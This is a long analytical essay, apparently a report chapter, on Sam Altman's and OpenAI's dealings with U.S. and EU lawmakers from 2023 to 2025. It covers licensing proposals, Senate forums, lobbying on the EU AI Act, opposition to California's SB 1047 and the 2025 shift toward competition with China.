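Releasing a model can also shorten the time it is supposed to give legislators to prepare. Marcus said that OpenAI's plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, led other developers within weeks to build Auto-GPT, a program that let a model act on the internet with little supervision. He also blamed competition with Microsoft over search for pushing Google's parent company to rush out products. A legislature that needs years to pass a law gains little from a few months' warning if each release speeds up the next one.

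### What the legislators saw for themselves

The known prompts from the dinner the night before were harmless, and ChatGPT handled them successfully. As far as anyone has reported, the House members saw what ChatGPT could do but saw no demonstration of the dangers Altman described.

Some dangers were impossible to demonstrate in 2023 because they concerned future models, but others were easy to show. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the hearing that her office had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about long lines at a real polling place, telling voters where to go instead. The tweet directed them to 1234 Elm Street, an address ChatGPT had made up. Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT, then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

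The senators' examples are useful because a model can be dangerous either because it is too powerful or because it is unreliable. Warning that a model will be too powerful makes it sound impressive, but warning that it sends voters to the wrong address gives no one a reason to buy it. Altman did say that ChatGPT still made mistakes, but he made the problem sound smaller by adding that users were "pretty sophisticated" about where the mistakes were likely to be.

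### Were the warnings advertising?

In March 2023, Brian Merchant had argued in the Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* that OpenAI's warnings were good marketing. He wrote that fear makes people curious to try the product and persuades companies that they must buy it before their competitors do. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers' fear of missing out had driven much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s.

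This is a better explanation of why a warning might attract customers than of why Altman would give one to a senator, who could restrict the product. But a legislator who believes a technology is enormously powerful may also place more value on the people who understand it. Merchant quoted a tweet in which Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrongly said that ChatGPT had decided to teach itself advanced chemistry. Murphy did not attribute the claim to OpenAI, but anyone who believed it would have been eager to hear from the company.

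There is also a good case that Altman was candid. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI and long before it had a product to promote, he called for government regulation of the most powerful AI. Even then, he wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", according to The New York Times. Merchant's theory also doesn't easily explain why Altman privately gave Ted Lieu an alarming forecast about jobs, when no customers were listening.

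Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that Altman's support for licensing, independent audits and clearer liability was consistent with other expert assessments (CNAS, 2023). Altman also told Graham that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. This was a real concession because people harmed by a chatbot might want to sue.

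Asking for regulation did Altman little harm at the hearing. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, called it historic that companies were pleading with senators to regulate them. Graham repeatedly interrupted Montgomery, who did not think a new agency was necessary, and said he could not understand her position. He then told Altman that he was on the right track. Congress was also unlikely to act soon, so a company could ask for a strict law with little risk that it would pass. According to Axios' *AI leaders* (2023), Congress had passed even naturally bipartisan technology bills only with enormous effort.

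A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters whether a company gives something up when it supports regulation. Suppose a senator thinks a company is equally likely to want strict rules or only goodwill. Suppose also that 90% of companies that want strict rules call for licensing, as do 80% of those that want only goodwill, because the call is easy to make and popular. Hearing the call should raise the senator's confidence that the company wants strict rules from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose the company instead supports a specific bill that would delay its next product. If 60% of companies that want strict rules would do this, but only 10% of those that want goodwill, the senator's confidence should rise from 50% to 86%.

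The better test is therefore how OpenAI responded to rules that would have restricted products it was already selling, and its record was mixed. Altman endorsed Blumenthal's idea of independent testing and labels like those on food, but did not promise Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that OpenAI would get artists' consent before training on their work. Zakrzewski and colleagues noted that he also sidestepped proposals to make companies disclose their training data.

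The strongest evidence against OpenAI came from documents that the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. Drawing on them, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI had repeatedly argued in 2022 that the European Union's planned AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 as "high risk". That label would have brought strict legal requirements, including transparency and human oversight.

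This lobbying fits what Altman told Hirono, and together they suggest that OpenAI was much more willing to accept regulation of future models than of current ones. The lobbying does not prove that Altman was insincere in Washington, since someone can believe that future models need licences and that GPT-3 does not. A New Yorker investigation later concluded that Altman had welcomed regulation publicly while quietly lobbying against it, but the passage that Nguyen (2026) quotes refers to reporting on the same European campaign, so it adds little independent evidence.

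Altman's emphasis had changed by the time he next testified to Congress, in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI. By then the mood in Washington had turned against regulation. He may have changed his mind, but the timing makes it look as if his emphasis depended partly on what the audience wanted to hear.

Altman was probably sincere about the dangers, but his warnings could still promote the company. In a blog post the week after the hearing, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI could make the future "dramatically more prosperous" if people managed the risk. A reader who believed both the promise and the warning would conclude that OpenAI was building something extraordinarily important.

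### The critics and the replies

Sarah West of the AI Now Institute saw an "irony" in people voicing concern about harms while rapidly selling the system that causes them. She also thought Altman's proposals were too weak because they did not limit police use of AI or the use of biometric data, such as face scans. OpenAI's Anna Makanju told the Times that the company did not want to repeat "previous technological revolutions", and that Altman had long thought it better to engage with regulators early. That explains why he came to Washington. OpenAI relied on a separate argument, iterative deployment, to justify continuing to release models before there were any rules.

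Other researchers objected to the senators' behaviour. Kennedy had asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a messaging app, told CNBC that people do not ask hard questions of someone they are fans of. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, said that Facebook had for years declared itself ready for regulation and then lobbied against it.

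Blumenthal thought the comparison with other technology companies was unfair. He told reporters that Altman was "night and day" compared with other chief executives, both in his rhetoric and in his willingness to commit to specific action. Altman did offer more specific proposals than most executives had, but the proposals did not bind OpenAI.

Blumenthal's confidence also came partly from private contact. At the hearing he told Altman that, having talked to him privately, he agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, likewise said that their conversations had led him to believe in Altman's values. Even Marcus said that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. But sincerity is a poor reason to leave decisions to one person, as Marcus later argued in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, where he opposed letting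 Altman decide alone whether to release a dangerous model.

Hawley was more cautious than Blumenthal. He told the Times that Altman seemed different from other executives but that senators should not be "too laudatory of his company just yet". Lieu called Altman "very direct", which partly answers Hawley's caution, since Altman had volunteered bad news about jobs, but does not address his worry that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them. Hawley preferred to let people harmed by AI sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits could take a decade and would leave gaps, such as when someone spread billions of pieces of misinformation.

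Blumenthal partly shared Hawley's doubts about an agency. He said the companies would "run circles around" it if it lacked money and scientific expertise. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told CNBC that the government could not properly support its existing agencies and that creating another would slow regulation.

Senators spent most of this hearing on elections, jobs, copyright, privacy and children, and Altman said near the end that this was appropriate. The hearing therefore does not fit the argument, made in a Scientific American opinion article, that warnings like his distracted regulators from real harms by directing them to imaginary ones. That criticism applies better to his licensing proposal, which was designed for models that did not yet exist.

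### Licensing and smaller developers

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who was at Stanford University, told the Times that Altman's proposals on licensing and testing could benefit established companies like his. "He's not only an expert, he's a stakeholder", she said. A small company would face nearly the same legal fees, safety tests and months of waiting for a licence as a large one. If a licence cost $5 million, the expense would be minor for OpenAI, but a startup with $10 million would spend half its money before it had sold anything.

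Altman raised this problem himself, telling Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that rules should not impose burdens "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He told Ossoff that Congress could set a threshold below which smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects (which publish their models for others to use) would not need a license. He said the easiest way to set it was by the computing power used to train a model, but he preferred to measure what the model could do.

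A threshold would protect small companies only until they tried to build models good enough to compete with OpenAI's. Altman also said a threshold based on computing power might have to fall as developers found more efficient methods. Lowering it makes sense for safety, because a model trained with less computing power can be just as dangerous, but it would bring more small developers into the licensing system over time. He wanted future standards to build on the ones OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which would give the company a head start in meeting them.

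When Booker asked whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control the most advanced models, Altman said there were benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. He expected only a few companies to build such models in any case, because of the resources needed to train them. If he was right, a licence fee would make little difference to who could compete in building them. A long wait for approval could matter more, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4 while a new rival waited for permission to release its first model.

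## What happened to the 2023 proposals by the end of 2024

In early September 2023, less than four months after Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license AI, the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed one in a "bipartisan framework" for an AI law. The framework was a short list of principles, not a bill. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal called it a milestone and hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year.

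### The Blumenthal and Hawley framework

The senators wanted an independent oversight body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Applicants would have to register information about their models, test them before deployment, and run programmes for managing risk, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could also audit applicants. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, under the title *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

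Altman had also asked for registration, licences and tests before release, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported in May. But Blumenthal and Hawley went further in ways that could hurt OpenAI. Altman had told Mazie Hirono that licensing was not meant for existing models, but the senators named GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, as an example of what would need a licence. They wanted developers to disclose essential information about training data, a subject Altman had sidestepped. They also wanted to let people harmed by AI sue, and to impose strict conflict-of-interest rules on the agency's staff to guard against regulatory capture.

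The idea of an agency predates Altman's testimony. Peter Welch had introduced his bill for a digital regulator in 2022, and Ted Lieu had argued for an AI agency in January 2023. According to Akin's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham also discussed the merits of a national regulator at the May hearing.

Altman has a better claim to credit for the licensing proposal, because he made it directly to the senators who later put it in their framework. But in June the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software, and Microsoft endorsed licensing too.

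Altman's influence does not easily explain Hawley's part in the framework. In May, Hawley had expected companies to capture any new agency and preferred to let injured people sue. The framework includes both an agency and a way to sue, so it looks like an ordinary bargain between two senators. Hawley had not warmed to the companies either. The week after the framework was announced, he refused to attend a private Senate meeting with their chief executives, calling it a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

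### The AI Insight Forums

That meeting was the first of nine AI Insight Forums, which Chuck Schumer hosted between 13 September and 6 December 2023. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. Schumer had argued that traditional committee hearings were not enough for a technology changing so quickly. The hosts invited all 100 senators and kept out the public and the press.

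*Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that each guest at the first forum had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice. More than 65 senators came but could not ask questions, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which pieced together the series from official statements, interviews and leaks. Nobody reported a company running a model for the senators, so the forum was a briefing rather than a demonstration.

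By Miller's estimate, about 60% of the guests at the first forum came from high-profile technology companies. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* similarly counted 13 technology chief executives among 22 expected guests, including Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, who no longer ran Microsoft and Google. The official list, published the next year, has 31 names, apparently because it includes colleagues who accompanied the main guests. Fifteen of the 31 worked for technology companies at the time, or 17 with Gates and Schmidt. Industry's share was therefore between about half and three-fifths, depending on who is included. The other guests included union leaders, civil rights advocates and a researcher who audits algorithms.

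Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who attended, objected to the secrecy and the senators' silence. She said that closed sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for lawmaking. Hawley told reporters he was disappointed that the session was not a real hearing, according to Confino's *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (2023). Before the session, more than 70 artists who use generative AI had complained in a letter to Schumer that companies dominated the conversation. Schumer replied that the group was "balanced and diverse", according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

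Some participants thought the private format worked. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" but said she learned a lot. Mike Capps, who runs the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro (2023) in *2023's most pleasant surprise* that senators asked well-informed questions and nobody was performing for television. He also saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes.

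Capps is a credible witness to the seventh forum, but his defence does not address Warren's complaint about the first, where senators had to sit and listen. The secrecy was also only partial, because the hosts later published links to the written statements guests had submitted in advance. Outsiders still cannot read how guests answered senators or one another, although these exchanges were the supposed advantage of bringing them together.

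### What the forums did to the licensing idea

After the first forum, Schumer said that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He took this as a message that Congress had to act, according to Senate Democrats' *Transcript*. But the question was so broad that people who wanted opposite laws could all say yes.

Altman still wanted licensing, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said it would stifle innovation, according to Hemmadi (2023), in *Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed*. In remarks that IBM previewed to reporters, Krishna warned that licensing would "inevitably favor large, well-funded incumbents and limit competition" (Michigan Public, 2023). IBM was also large and well funded, but it had less to gain than OpenAI from a rule that protected the makers of the most capable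 models. Guests also disagreed about whether Congress should create an agency or rely on existing ones, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One person in the room told Jalonick and O'Brien that independent assessments of AI systems had broad support.

Confino observed that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after Meta made its Llama 2 model free to the public. Legislators are still better off meeting with several competitors together than having dinner with one, since Krishna could tell senators what was wrong with Altman's proposal.

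Later guest lists varied widely. Leaders of five unions were among the 15 guests at the third forum, on work. Margaret Mitchell, who had complained in May that lawmakers were hearing from industry first, spoke at the fourth. But only three of the 21 guests at the ninth forum, on national security, came from civil society groups or unions. Schumer opened that discussion by asking Schmidt several questions about military AI, and Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money.

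The eighth forum, on "doomsday scenarios", most closely matched the reasons Altman had given for licensing. OpenAI sent Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, who had briefed the House as an MIT professor that April. Schumer asked each guest how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

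This is one participant's impression, but it complicates the theory that companies exaggerate danger to sell their products. At least among these guests, people with money in AI were apparently more likely to deny the danger. The guests also discussed whether alarm about AI was a ploy by companies like OpenAI to keep out competitors, and some told Miller that the group quickly rejected the idea. The rejection is poor evidence either way, because people from both OpenAI and Anthropic were present.

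### The Senate roadmap of May 2024

At the last forum, Schumer said Congress was working on "bipartisan, comprehensive legislation". Five months later, he and his three co-hosts published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024), a 31-page list of suggestions for Senate committees. It proposes no licensing scheme or new agency. The lawyers Fechner, Shapanka and Klein noted in *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (2024) that the senators did not "even contemplate" a comprehensive AI law.

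The proposal for pre-release approval was reduced to a request that committees develop a framework for deciding when the law should require a model to be evaluated before deployment. Congress would then have to pass a requirement based on that framework, and even then a developer might only have to test a model, not wait for permission to release it. In the meantime, the senators encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet standards set by the industry itself.

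They also asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do, the approach Altman had preferred when Jon Ossoff asked him for a threshold. Altman may have influenced this request, but so may guests at the forums, who had proposed several ways to decide which systems to regulate.

The senators were much more definite about money, and wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt had chaired and which finished its work in 2021, so it did not come from Altman's testimony. According to the roadmap, everyone at the second forum had agreed on spending at least that much. Many of them were professors, technology investors or heads of AI companies, who could expect to benefit.

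The roadmap also supports a strong federal privacy law and considering whether developers need clearer liability when they cause harm. Many companies would have been happy to do without either, which is evidence against the idea that industry swapped regulation for subsidies. The roadmap included only what both parties might accept. Young had said before the first forum that he wanted to avoid acting "more boldly or over-broadly" than necessary, and some Republicans were wary of copying Europe. These constraints made a licensing agency unlikely, regardless of what OpenAI wanted.

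### OpenAI and the European AI Act

The European Union was further ahead in drafting a law, so OpenAI had to respond to legal text there before it did in the United States. Perrigo reported that OpenAI's 2022 lobbying against treating general-purpose systems as "high risk" began with a meeting in Brussels that June. Three OpenAI employees told European Commission officials they worried that the law would cover too many systems. An official who knew about the meeting said OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

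In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. The company argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although someone could use it in a high-risk way. It opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they generated text or images that a person could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought it was enough to require labels on AI-generated content and to tell people when they were talking to a machine. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions, and freedom to make urgent safety updates without a long official assessment.

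Some of this was reasonable, since a model that helps a teacher draft exam questions is less dangerous than one that decides who passes, and a developer should be able to fix a dangerous fault quickly. But OpenAI also suggested that its own precautions should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate".

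The European Parliament's version of the Act, approved in June 2023, did not include the amendment that OpenAI opposed. It had a separate category for "foundation models", which OpenAI supported, with fewer duties than the high-risk category. "They got what they asked for", said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. The text did match OpenAI's requests, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to ease the burden on developers of general-purpose systems, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's white paper mattered. The Parliament's text was a negotiating position, and the EU adopted the final law in 2024.

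OpenAI told Perrigo that European policymakers had asked for the white paper and that the company supported the EU's goal of making AI tools safe. In May 2023 it still defended that goal but resisted parts of the law, and Altman said OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the threat.

On 31 March 2023, six weeks before the House dinner, OpenAI also demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to European officials working on the Act. An employee said that OpenAI could adjust the model's instructions so that it refused, for example, to explain how to make dangerous substances. Perrigo pointed out that users had found ways around such refusals. Jack Clark had shown American legislators this kind of failure with Claude, but the official record of OpenAI's meeting, as Perrigo describes it, covers only the safeguards working.

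The Commission kept that record, and Perrigo obtained it through a freedom of information request within three months. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, so a reporter could not have used it to get a similar account of the House dinner.

### OpenAI and California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop. Developers would have had to test these systems for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut them down, according to McKay's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. They would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes and send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance. A company that broke these rules could have faced a lawsuit and civil penalties, according to NDTV's *OpenAI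 Says California's Controversial AI Bill Will Hurt Innovation*.

SB 1047 was milder than what Altman had requested in May 2023 because it would not have required developers to get a licence. It would have required tests before release, as he had proposed, and its cost threshold would have exempted the small companies he had said he wanted to protect.

OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) said it supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely but objected mainly on two grounds. It argued that chemical, biological and nuclear dangers are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for scarce specialists. It also argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow innovation, weaken the country's position against China and drive engineers out of California.

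Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, although Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who signed the letter, objected to the attorney general's role and to a new state board for frontier models. Kwon did not explain why the required tests or the shutdown capability would be unreasonable.

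Altman had taken his licensing proposal to Congress, so OpenAI's preference for federal law was not new. A single national regulator makes more sense than 50 state ones, but the argument would have been stronger if Congress had been close to passing something similar. Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported: one to back the new US AI Safety Institute, one to widen researchers' access to AI resources, and one to support AI education. As he described them, none would have required OpenAI to test a model before releasing it. The Senate's roadmap had also endorsed the bill on research access and drawn on part of the one backing the institute.

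SB 1047 was specific enough to test a company's support for regulation. In the earlier hypothetical, 40% of companies that want strict rules would oppose such a bill, as would 90% of those that want only goodwill. A company's opposition should therefore lower a senator's confidence that it wants strict rules from 50% to 31%. But a company could want strict rules and sincerely object to a state making them. If that raised opposition among companies that want strict rules to 70%, the senator's confidence should fall only to 44%.

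California's legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

### No federal licensing law

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023 or 2024. An update to *Group of U.S. Senators Unveils Comprehensive Policy Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (Werner, 2024) reported that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law in August 2025. Altman's requests had also changed. *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* (GZERO Media) reported that he asked Washington for better security, investment in data centres and export controls in a July 2024 opinion article.

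Licensing had entered the Senate's discussions with OpenAI's backing, and two influential senators had adopted a stricter form of it than Altman proposed. This is some evidence that a developer can help put a proposal before lawmakers, and stronger evidence that it cannot control what they do with it. The outcome was not a simple defeat for OpenAI, though, because no federal law required it to seek a licence for GPT-4, and when a state legislature passed a milder version of what Altman had requested, the company was among its opponents.

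## OpenAI's January 2025 showing and the turn to competition with China

On 30 January 2025, ten days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, OpenAI invited lawmakers, officials, policy thinkers and journalists to a rented office near Capitol Hill to see Deep Research, which it had not yet released. The tool searches the internet and writes a report with citations. Sam Altman spoke, and Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, demonstrated it.

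### Publicity and guests

Some guests probably arrived with high expectations. On the weekend of the inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for government officials on 30 January. The same column predicted that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps instead of answering a single question. The column's examples were an agent that would design, test and deliver payment software, one that would analyse an investment using thousands of sources, and one that would organise a company retreat. Of these, Deep Research resembled only the investment analyst.

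Axios based the prediction on sources in the government and at leading AI companies. It reported that several OpenAI employees had told friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress, but warned that investors profit from hype and that models still make things up.

The morning after the event, Axios (2025) named nine of the guests. Only one, Mike Rounds, was a sitting member of Congress. Four held or were about to take jobs in the new administration, including Doug Burgum, whom the Senate had confirmed as interior secretary that day, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI. The other four had left government, among them Patrick McHenry, a former chair of the House Financial Services Committee. Other members of Congress and their staff may have come, but this was a much smaller audience of legislators than Altman had at the House dinner in 2023.

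Rounds had co-hosted Chuck Schumer's AI forums and helped produce the roadmap that followed, so he is the kind of active ally whom Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to help. Burgum was useful to OpenAI because his department controls large areas of federal land and the energy production on it, and OpenAI needed a great deal of electricity.

Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI had never before shown unreleased technology to American government officials. That is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' report that Altman previewed GPT-4 for members of Congress at a breakfast in January 2023. Both reports could be right if Axios meant only executive branch officials, or if Altman described GPT-4 at the breakfast without demonstrating it.

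On Sunday 2 February, three days after the showing, OpenAI released Deep Research to subscribers who paid $200 a month, so the guests could then check what they had seen.

### Einstein for energy secretary

Weil asked Deep Research for a detailed report on Albert Einstein, imagining that a Senate aide needed it for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary. According to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, the tool described Einstein's background and personality and suggested five questions a senator could ask to judge whether he was right for the job.

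Like Altman's post office bill in 2023, this was a joke about the audience's own work. The task was harder, because the tool had to find material and relate it to a particular job. The demonstration was also a more direct sales pitch, since confirmation hearings were under way that month and anyone working in a Senate office could see what the tool was for.

But Einstein is an easy test, because he is very well documented, the main facts of his life are settled, and a mistake about him would do little harm. A real nominee usually has business interests, half-reported disputes and enemies who spread stories. OpenAI admitted that Deep Research could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Those faults would matter much more in a report on a real nominee. It is unclear whether Weil mentioned them at the event. He did say that the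 reports had citations, but these can be wrong too, and an aide who checks them all loses some of the time the tool saved.

Weil also said that the tool could do in five to 30 minutes what would take a person from 30 minutes to 30 days. If the tool takes 30 minutes, its speed ranges from no faster than a person to 480 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. The guests could not tell from a single report on Einstein where in this range most of their own work would fall.

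Altman's forecast was even harder to assess. He said his "intuition" was that agents like these would be a "single-digit percent" of the economic value passed to the American economy. The remark is garbled, but if he meant a single-digit share of the whole economy, then about $30 trillion a year, the figure would be between $300 billion and $2.7 trillion. Weil's demonstration could not have supported an estimate of that size.

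### DeepSeek, data centres and government contracts

On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that Axios described as cheaper and smaller than OpenAI's o1 but comparable in ability. The release set off a huge fall in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price (Acemoglu, 2025), and some commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". OpenAI said it was looking into signs that DeepSeek had "distilled" OpenAI's models by using their outputs to train its own, which OpenAI's terms forbid.

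Altman had scheduled the Washington event before DeepSeek's R1 came out. The Washington Times (2025) called Deep Research OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek, and it may have worked as one. OpenAI had already been talking about a race, and DeepSeek gave it a better example for that argument. Earlier in January, the company had published an "Economic Blueprint" for American AI policy, and *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, a critical commentary, quotes its head of information security calling AI "the ultimate race".

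The example was also awkward for OpenAI because, the week before the event, Altman had stood beside Trump to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500 billion in American data centres. Guests asked why OpenAI needed so much if a Chinese company could nearly match o1 on a small budget. Altman answered that the country still had to build expensive computing infrastructure to stay ahead, and that "democratic values" had to win the race. A journalist who was there noticed that nobody challenged his answer.

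Altman set out the reasoning more fully that May in his written testimony to the Senate, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the cost by the same factor. If one step costs ten times as much, two steps cost 100 times as much. Spending on that scale makes sense only if the value of each step grows at least as fast as the cost. If each step multiplied the cost by ten and the value by only five, the return on a dollar would halve every time. Altman wrote that OpenAI believed value grew faster than cost, but he gave no evidence.

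He also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. If so, a cheap rival to o1 was roughly what people should have expected, and not much reason for alarm about China.

At the event, OpenAI also announced that it had agreed to put o1 or a similar model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where researchers from two other national laboratories could use it too. House members had watched ChatGPT in 2023 as a product they might regulate, but by the time officials watched Deep Research, the government had just become a closer partner of OpenAI. It also helped OpenAI that House staff had just lost permission to use DeepSeek's products on their work devices.

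### A dull show to a willing audience

Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, attended the event and wrote on his Substack that it was a two-hour "dog-and-pony show" for a "wholly unimpressive preview" of something other laboratories seemed to have demonstrated already. He complained that Altman's team had used some form of the word "excited" several hundred times, which was probably an exaggeration, since that would be more than once a minute. He also doubted that great engineers necessarily had useful thoughts about labour markets, education or government reform.

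Cass was right that the idea was not new, since Google had launched its own research agent, also called Deep Research, in December 2024. But he was already sceptical when he arrived. In American Compass' *A useful lesson in AI capabilities, and the misunderstandings thereof*, he had argued that people who expect AI to replace human judgement tend not to understand what judgement is, and had written that his own experiments with AI on policy questions disappointed him. His account is still valuable because he put his name to it, which none of the bored guests at the 2023 dinner did.

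Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said people still listened to OpenAI because the leaders of both parties were intensely focused on keeping America's lead in AI. OpenAI would have "open ears in Washington", he said, as long as it could show that it was contributing to that lead.

Cass and Allen can both be right. If Allen is right, the quality of the demonstration hardly mattered, because the audience already wanted a strong American AI company and OpenAI only had to look like one. Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions implies that a warm reception would then be weak evidence that the showing changed anyone's mind.

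### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

In May, Altman testified to Congress for the first time in two years, at a hearing of the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz. Cruz had announced in the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) that the hearing would examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance. In his opening statement, printed in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he presented the country with a choice between entrepreneurial freedom and Europe's "command and control policies".

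The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Smith told the senators that each company's success depended on the others', so the four witnesses' opinions were not independent. The panel had no outside critic like Gary Marcus, who had testified in 2023.

Lima-Strong (2025), who published a transcript for Tech Policy Press, noted a marked shift in Altman's posture. These are his positions at the two hearings:

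| Subject | May 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences | A heavy-handed approval process like Europe's would be "disastrous" |
| Standards | Models should have to meet safety standards before release | Industry should work out standards first, and a government body can then adopt them |
| Outside testing | Independent experts should audit models | Outside testers are a critical part of OpenAI's own process |
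| Level of government | A federal agency should do the licensing | One "light touch" federal framework is fine, but 50 sets of state rules would be "quite bad" |
| Main request | Regulation of future models | Data centres, energy, chips, faster permits and legal certainty about training data |

Cruz's question was leading. He asked how harmful it would be if America adopted a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and few executives would have defended a process described that way. Altman could also have opposed approval for every model while still wanting licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, as he had in 2023.

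Altman's 2025 testimony weakens that defence. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. By his own account, the models that needed licences were now much closer, yet he no longer asked for licences. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* points out that a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation.

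Altman's position on standards changed less than his 2025 answer suggests. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) shows Altman as the only witness who did not say yes. "I don't think we need it", he said. "It can be helpful." But Cantwell was comparing AI standards to the technical protocols that let computers exchange web pages, which are different from the safety tests Altman had wanted in 2023. A person could think such standards unnecessary and still think safety tests essential, though Altman did not use the occasion to ask for the tests.

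Altman told Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, that self-regulation was not enough, and he agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. Cruz asked about preemption and a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach with a light touch sounded great. Smith, by contrast, still mentioned "pre-release reviews" as something the federal government could lead on, although he too opposed making companies wait for approval.

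Altman's written testimony included three sentences on safety. He acknowledged that more capable AI would create new risks, but said that OpenAI tested its models relentlessly and led the industry in transparency. He did not propose any regulation of AI.

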